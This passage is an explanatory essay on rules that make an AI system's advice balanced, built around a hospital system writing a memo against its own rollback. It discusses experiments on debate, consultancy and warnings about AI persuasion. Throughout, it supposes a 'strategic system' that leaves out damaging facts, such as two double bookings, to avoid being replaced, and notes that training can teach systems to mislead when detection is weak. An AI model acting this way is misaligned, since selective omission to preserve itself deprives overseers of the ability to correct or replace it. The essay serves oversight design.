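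In an ordinary trial, this part of the rule covers law but not facts, because the opposing lawyer can find and present the damaging facts. Rule 3.3 is stricter when only one side appears, such as when a lawyer asks a judge for an emergency order without notifying the opponent. The lawyer must then disclose all the material facts they know, including the harmful ones, so that the judge can make an informed decision. The hospital memo is much closer to this situation than to a trial, because nobody appears for the other side. Under an equivalent rule, the system would have to report the two double bookings if it knew about them, even if no manager asked.

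| Rule | Who picks the contrary material | What it must include | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair balance in drug advertising | The FDA, to a large extent, by approving the label | Each risk on the label in print, and the most important ones on television | The FDA |
| Lawyer's duty, both sides present | The lawyer, under a fixed definition | Binding legal authority directly against the client, if the opponent hasn't cited it | The judge, the opposing lawyer and disciplinary bodies |
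| Lawyer's duty, one side present | The lawyer, under a fixed definition | All material facts that the lawyer knows | The judge and disciplinary bodies, perhaps after the opponent learns of the order |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The model | The strongest arguments for each position, in proportion | OpenAI and outside researchers |

Drug companies and lawyers can lose money or a licence if caught breaking the rules. An AI system doesn't face the same penalties, although its developer can retrain it and its overseers can replace it. The threat of replacement may be a poor deterrent when the dispute is about whether to replace the system, since a system that expects to be replaced anyway has little more to lose by leaving something out.

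### Five rules for the same memo

An overseer could write at least five different rules for the memo. Each makes one way of misleading the managers harder but leaves another available.

| Rule | What it prevents | What the system can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention any counterpoint | Silence about the other side | Pick a harmless point | Some readers may trust the memo too much |
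| State the most damaging counterpoint | Picking a harmless point | Word it mildly, or omit several smaller points that matter more together | Someone has to judge which point is worst |
| Open all material evidence to inspection | Hiding facts that are in the records | Bury a fact in detail, or never collect it | Readers' time |
| Let a separate party choose and argue the other side | Choosing and wording the objections to its own view | Exploit an opponent who is less skilled or misses the same facts | A second adviser, and less trust in good advice |
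| Tell readers that the system has a stake | Passing for a neutral adviser | Leave out anything it likes | Readers may discount good advice too |

If a system must state the most damaging counterpoint, someone can prove that it broke the rule, an advantage the table doesn't show. A system that offers the screens as its counterpoint complies with the weakest rule, but if it presents them as the worst fact in the records, any nurse who knows about the double bookings can show that it is wrong. Requiring the most damaging counterpoint therefore works best when other people have seen the same records.

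Stating the worst fact still doesn't give the whole case. In the example with odds, a trusting manager who heard it was too confident in the current version. A strategic system might also arrange for its problems to be small and numerous. If nurses had written forty notes about rushed cleaning, late equipment and confused handovers, no single note would look very damaging. The rule could require the worst pattern as well as the worst event, but then two honest people might disagree about which pattern is worst.

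Opening the records makes the choice of counterpoint less important, because the managers and anyone they trust can look for themselves. But access helps only if people use it well. In the second experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people read long answers written by GPT-4 and could research them online. One group also received advice from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

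People may have looked for pages that agreed with the answer they had just read, or may not have known enough to recognise a page that contradicted it. A hospital manager might open the log, see many pages of routine changes and feel reassured. The system should therefore link each claim to the entry that supports it and list the records it searched. The list would let a manager distinguish a system that found nothing in the log from one that never opened it. The list would not help if the system had avoided an investigation that might have produced bad news.

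### Showing people both sides

Recchia and colleagues tested something closer to a separate advocate in their first experiment. They were studying scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers had tested the AI model on the questions beforehand and chose each person's four so that the model was right on exactly three. They told people only that the model was right most of the time.

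Participants first guessed alone and said how confident they were. Half then read two arguments written by an AI model, one for each answer. Everyone could question the model for as long as they liked before giving a final answer. By design, the two halves differed only in whether they read the arguments and in a bonus scheme, which made no detectable difference.

Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model. Those who had read both moved towards the model's own answer by 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for those who hadn't. Someone who began at 50 percent would move to about 74 percent with the first shift and 83 percent with the second.

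People's final accuracy was 73 percent with both arguments and 69 percent without them, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone was 75 percent accurate, so on average people would have done slightly better by always accepting its answers.

People who had read both arguments also had less accurate confidence. Their Brier score, which is the average squared error in their probabilities, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others (lower is better). This is a little surprising, because 74 percent is almost the right confidence for an undecided person to have in a model that is right three times in four. But averages can hide large differences between people, and some may have moved a long way towards the worse argument.

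Encouragingly, people who had read both arguments were more often correct on the questions that the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues found this in an unplanned, exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. They had planned to test whether the arguments made people better at following the model when it was right and resisting it when it was wrong, and they found no clear sign of this. A general drop in deference could explain some of the improvement even if people couldn't tell which of the model's answers were wrong.

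Across both groups, people correctly overruled the model in 72 of the 192 cases where its original answer was wrong. The researchers read those conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had switched to supporting the right answer, so people hadn't needed to catch a mistake. In 40 others, people had got the model to contradict itself or had pieced together the answer from several replies. This suggests that the managers should question the hospital's system from several directions and look for inconsistencies. However, a stronger system may contradict itself less often. The models in this experiment dated from 2023, and it would probably be much harder to find the flaws in a current model's argument for a wrong answer.

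The same AI wrote the arguments for both sides here, and it had no stake in the answer. A strategic system asked to write both memos could write a weaker one for the rollback. That is the reason for choosing a separate party, probably one who knows things the system doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic study of people working with AI and found that knowledge the models lacked had probably contributed to its good results. That advantage is likely to shrink as models improve, but a nurse who fixed a double booking by hand still knows something about the hospital that a second AI system wouldn't know unless someone had recorded it.

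### Debate and the single adviser

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each can attack the other's claims, and a person or a weaker AI system acts as judge. The proposal works only if it is easier to argue persuasively for the truth than for a falsehood.

Researchers usually compare debate with what they call consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In an early experiment in 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people play the debaters and the adviser. Judges who had not read the text under discussion were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after consultancy. When Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI advisers of different strengths in 2024, judges agreed more often with the stronger ones. This made the judges less accurate, because the adviser had to argue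 for the wrong answer half the time.

Debate can more easily outperform a single adviser that is wrong half the time, because a judge who always believes that adviser will be right only half the time. Someone who always believed the model in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues would have been right on 75 percent of the questions. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tried letting the adviser choose which answer to defend. Recchia and colleagues conclude from that work and their own that a single adviser that chooses its side is hard to outperform reliably.

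The hospital's system is more like the adviser with an assigned answer. It argues for staying in service whether or not that is the better choice. If a rollback would be better in half of such disputes, a manager who always followed its memos would be wrong half the time. So the early experiments may be a better guide to a strategic system than to an honest one, even though they exaggerate how much debate would improve on ordinary AI advice. But an overseer seldom knows in advance whether a strategic system or an honest one wrote the memo.

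It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the exchange itself. In 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained AI models to debate and compared the results with several alternatives. The strongest alternative was a pair of advisers who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other. A hospital could therefore gain something by asking an engineer for a second memo, without organising a debate. The second memo should not be a reply to the first, because then the system would still have chosen which issues to discuss.

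Debate also works best when the judge has no prior opinion and doesn't know which side the AI system favours. The managers know which side their system favours, since it is asking to stay in service. They could have a colleague remove the authors' names from the two memos and reword phrases such as "the current version should stay in service" in neutral terms. That wouldn't remove the managers' existing opinions, and they might still guess which memo came from the system, but it would take very little effort.

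Besides judges' accuracy, these methods can be compared by how strongly they reward the arguer for telling the truth instead of deceiving, a measure Sudhir and colleagues proposed in 2025. This is arguably the better test of a rule for systems that learn. Suppose managers catch a misleading memo 30 percent of the time, and a system that is caught ends up no worse off than if it had written an honest memo. A system trained to win would still learn to mislead them. Adding an opponent who catches the omission 80 percent of the time reduces the incentive to mislead, and a penalty for being caught reduces it further. A method that only modestly improves the judge's accuracy today could therefore have a larger effect on what systems learn to write.

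### Warning readers about the arguer

Requiring a warning is the least burdensome of the five rules. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested warnings about political bias on 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters hope for. Participants discussed that belief for three rounds with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful.

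Before the conversation, some people read nothing about bias. Others read that AI models can have biases that the companies try to correct. The remaining two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources on the opposing political side. The group given the strongest version also learned about the possible political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed.

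People's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, with the strongest warning. The milder warning about the opposing side reduced persuasion by 23 percent. Both warnings reduced persuasion more than the statement about bias in general. People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and they weren't noticeably more dismissive. Arguing is better than refusing to listen, but they may have been defending their party rather than testing the evidence.

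Democrats and Republicans read opposite warnings about the same model's training data, so at most one warning could be true. The warnings reduced persuasion in both parties, with no clear difference between them. Apparently a false warning can work too, so anyone who dislikes accurate advice can easily make it less persuasive.

In September 2026, Orchinik and Rand published *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which tested a nonpartisan warning. They told participants that AI systems make honest mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning and a more specific version reduced the change in participants' views by 48 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 37 to 60 percent. One experiment used GPT-4.1 to discuss housing, and the other used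 the newer Grok 4.5 and covered 15 political topics.

This reduction sounds smaller when given in points. People who saw no warning moved by about 8.4 points out of 100, and the warnings reduced that by around 2 to 4 points. These warnings didn't significantly lower people's trust in generative AI as a whole, whereas the warnings about party bias slightly lowered it.

In the second experiment, also telling some people exactly which view the AI had instructions to promote made no detectable difference. For the hospital, this suggests that "this system has a stake in the decision" may be a less useful part of a warning than "it may have left out facts that count against it", especially as the managers already know about the stake and could use the statement about omissions to work out what to look for.

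These results may not conflict with the conspiracy-theory experiment, in which telling people that the AI would try to change their minds had no detectable effect. That experiment couldn't rule out a reduction of 48 percent. The topics also differed. Orchinik and Rand chose political disputes with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they caution that a warning may work differently on questions of fact.

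### The cost when the system is right

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment also shows that a warning can have a drawback, since the AI was arguing for the experts' view. Among people who had read no warning, 34 percent gave up their mistaken belief entirely or adopted the economists' view, compared with 22 percent of those who had read the strongest warning. If the economists are right, the strongest warning kept about 12 in every 100 people from dropping a mistaken belief.

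Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning also weakens accurate or helpful persuasion, and they recommend that others test this. Without such a test, only someone who already thinks the AI is wrong has reason to welcome a large reduction in persuasion. An overseer needs a rule that makes people reject bad advice more often than it makes them reject good advice.

How much more often depends on how reliable the system is. Suppose its advice is right in a fraction *p* of cases. A new rule raises the share of bad advice that people reject by *g* percentage points and lowers the share of good advice that they accept by *l* points. People make more correct decisions overall only if

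(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *l*.

If a system is right three times in four, like the model in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the rule helps overall only if it gains more than three points on bad advice for every point it loses on good advice. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, the gain must be more than 19 points. General suspicion therefore does more harm relative to its benefit as AI systems get better.

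The calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, but overseers usually shouldn't. If the managers roll back a good update, staff spend two days scheduling by hand and patients wait longer, but if they keep a faulty one, a surgeon may be unavailable in an emergency. Suppose accepting bad advice does 20 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. Each point gained then counts 20 times as much, so a rule that gains one point for every point it loses does slightly more good than harm, even when the system is right 95 percent of the time. The managers might therefore want a second advocate for decisions about replacing the system or switching off a safety feature, but not for its daily advice on which theatre to clean first.

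Adding a second advocate can recreate the problem of false balance. Someone whose job is to oppose the system must find something to say even when the system is plainly right, and a skilled advocate may say it persuasively. One remedy is to let the second party agree with the system. An engineer who has read the whole log and reports that the case for the rollback is weak gives the managers more useful evidence than an engineer who always objects.

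Requiring the full evidence or the most damaging fact has less of this drawback. If the system is right, the full evidence supports it, and the managers can see this by reading further. A warning contains no facts about the two versions, so a manager made suspicious by it must look elsewhere to resolve the suspicion. It makes sense to give the warning together with the records, or with the name of someone who can answer questions about them.

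### Keeping the weak rule

A requirement to mention at least one counterpoint is the easiest of these rules to get around, but an overseer who adopts a stronger rule still has good reasons to keep this one. It applies to thousands of minor memos that nobody will pay a second advocate to answer. The arguer also loses little by following it, because rebutting an objection doesn't make a message less persuasive on average.

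The rule makes the arguer look for objections. An honest system may have recommended the current version because it read the waiting times first. If it must look for objections, it may open the log, find the double bookings and change its recommendation. The benefit is greatest if it searches before it reaches a conclusion. A system that adds a counterpoint after writing its memo may treat the search as a formality, as people often do.

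The search has a different effect on a strategic system. Once the system has opened the log, it can no longer truthfully say that it didn't know what was there. If the hospital records which files the system opens, and the system can't alter that record, an investigator can later compare the record with the memo and more easily tell deliberate omissions from ignorance.

An auditor can also compare many memos and check the choice of counterpoints for a pattern, as with one-sided doubts. Suppose the auditor collects ten memos on different decisions, and independent experts rank three known objections in each case by importance. If the system picked one of the three at random each time, it would choose the weakest in nine or more memos in only about one of every 2,800 sets of ten. A one-sided memo gives the auditor less evidence, because the lack of objections could mean that the system found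 none, ignored them or never looked.

Overseers can get these benefits without telling readers that a memo with a counterpoint is balanced. They could label the counterpoint "one consideration against this recommendation, chosen by the system". The label is accurate, and a manager who reads it may well ask what other considerations against the recommendation the system left out.
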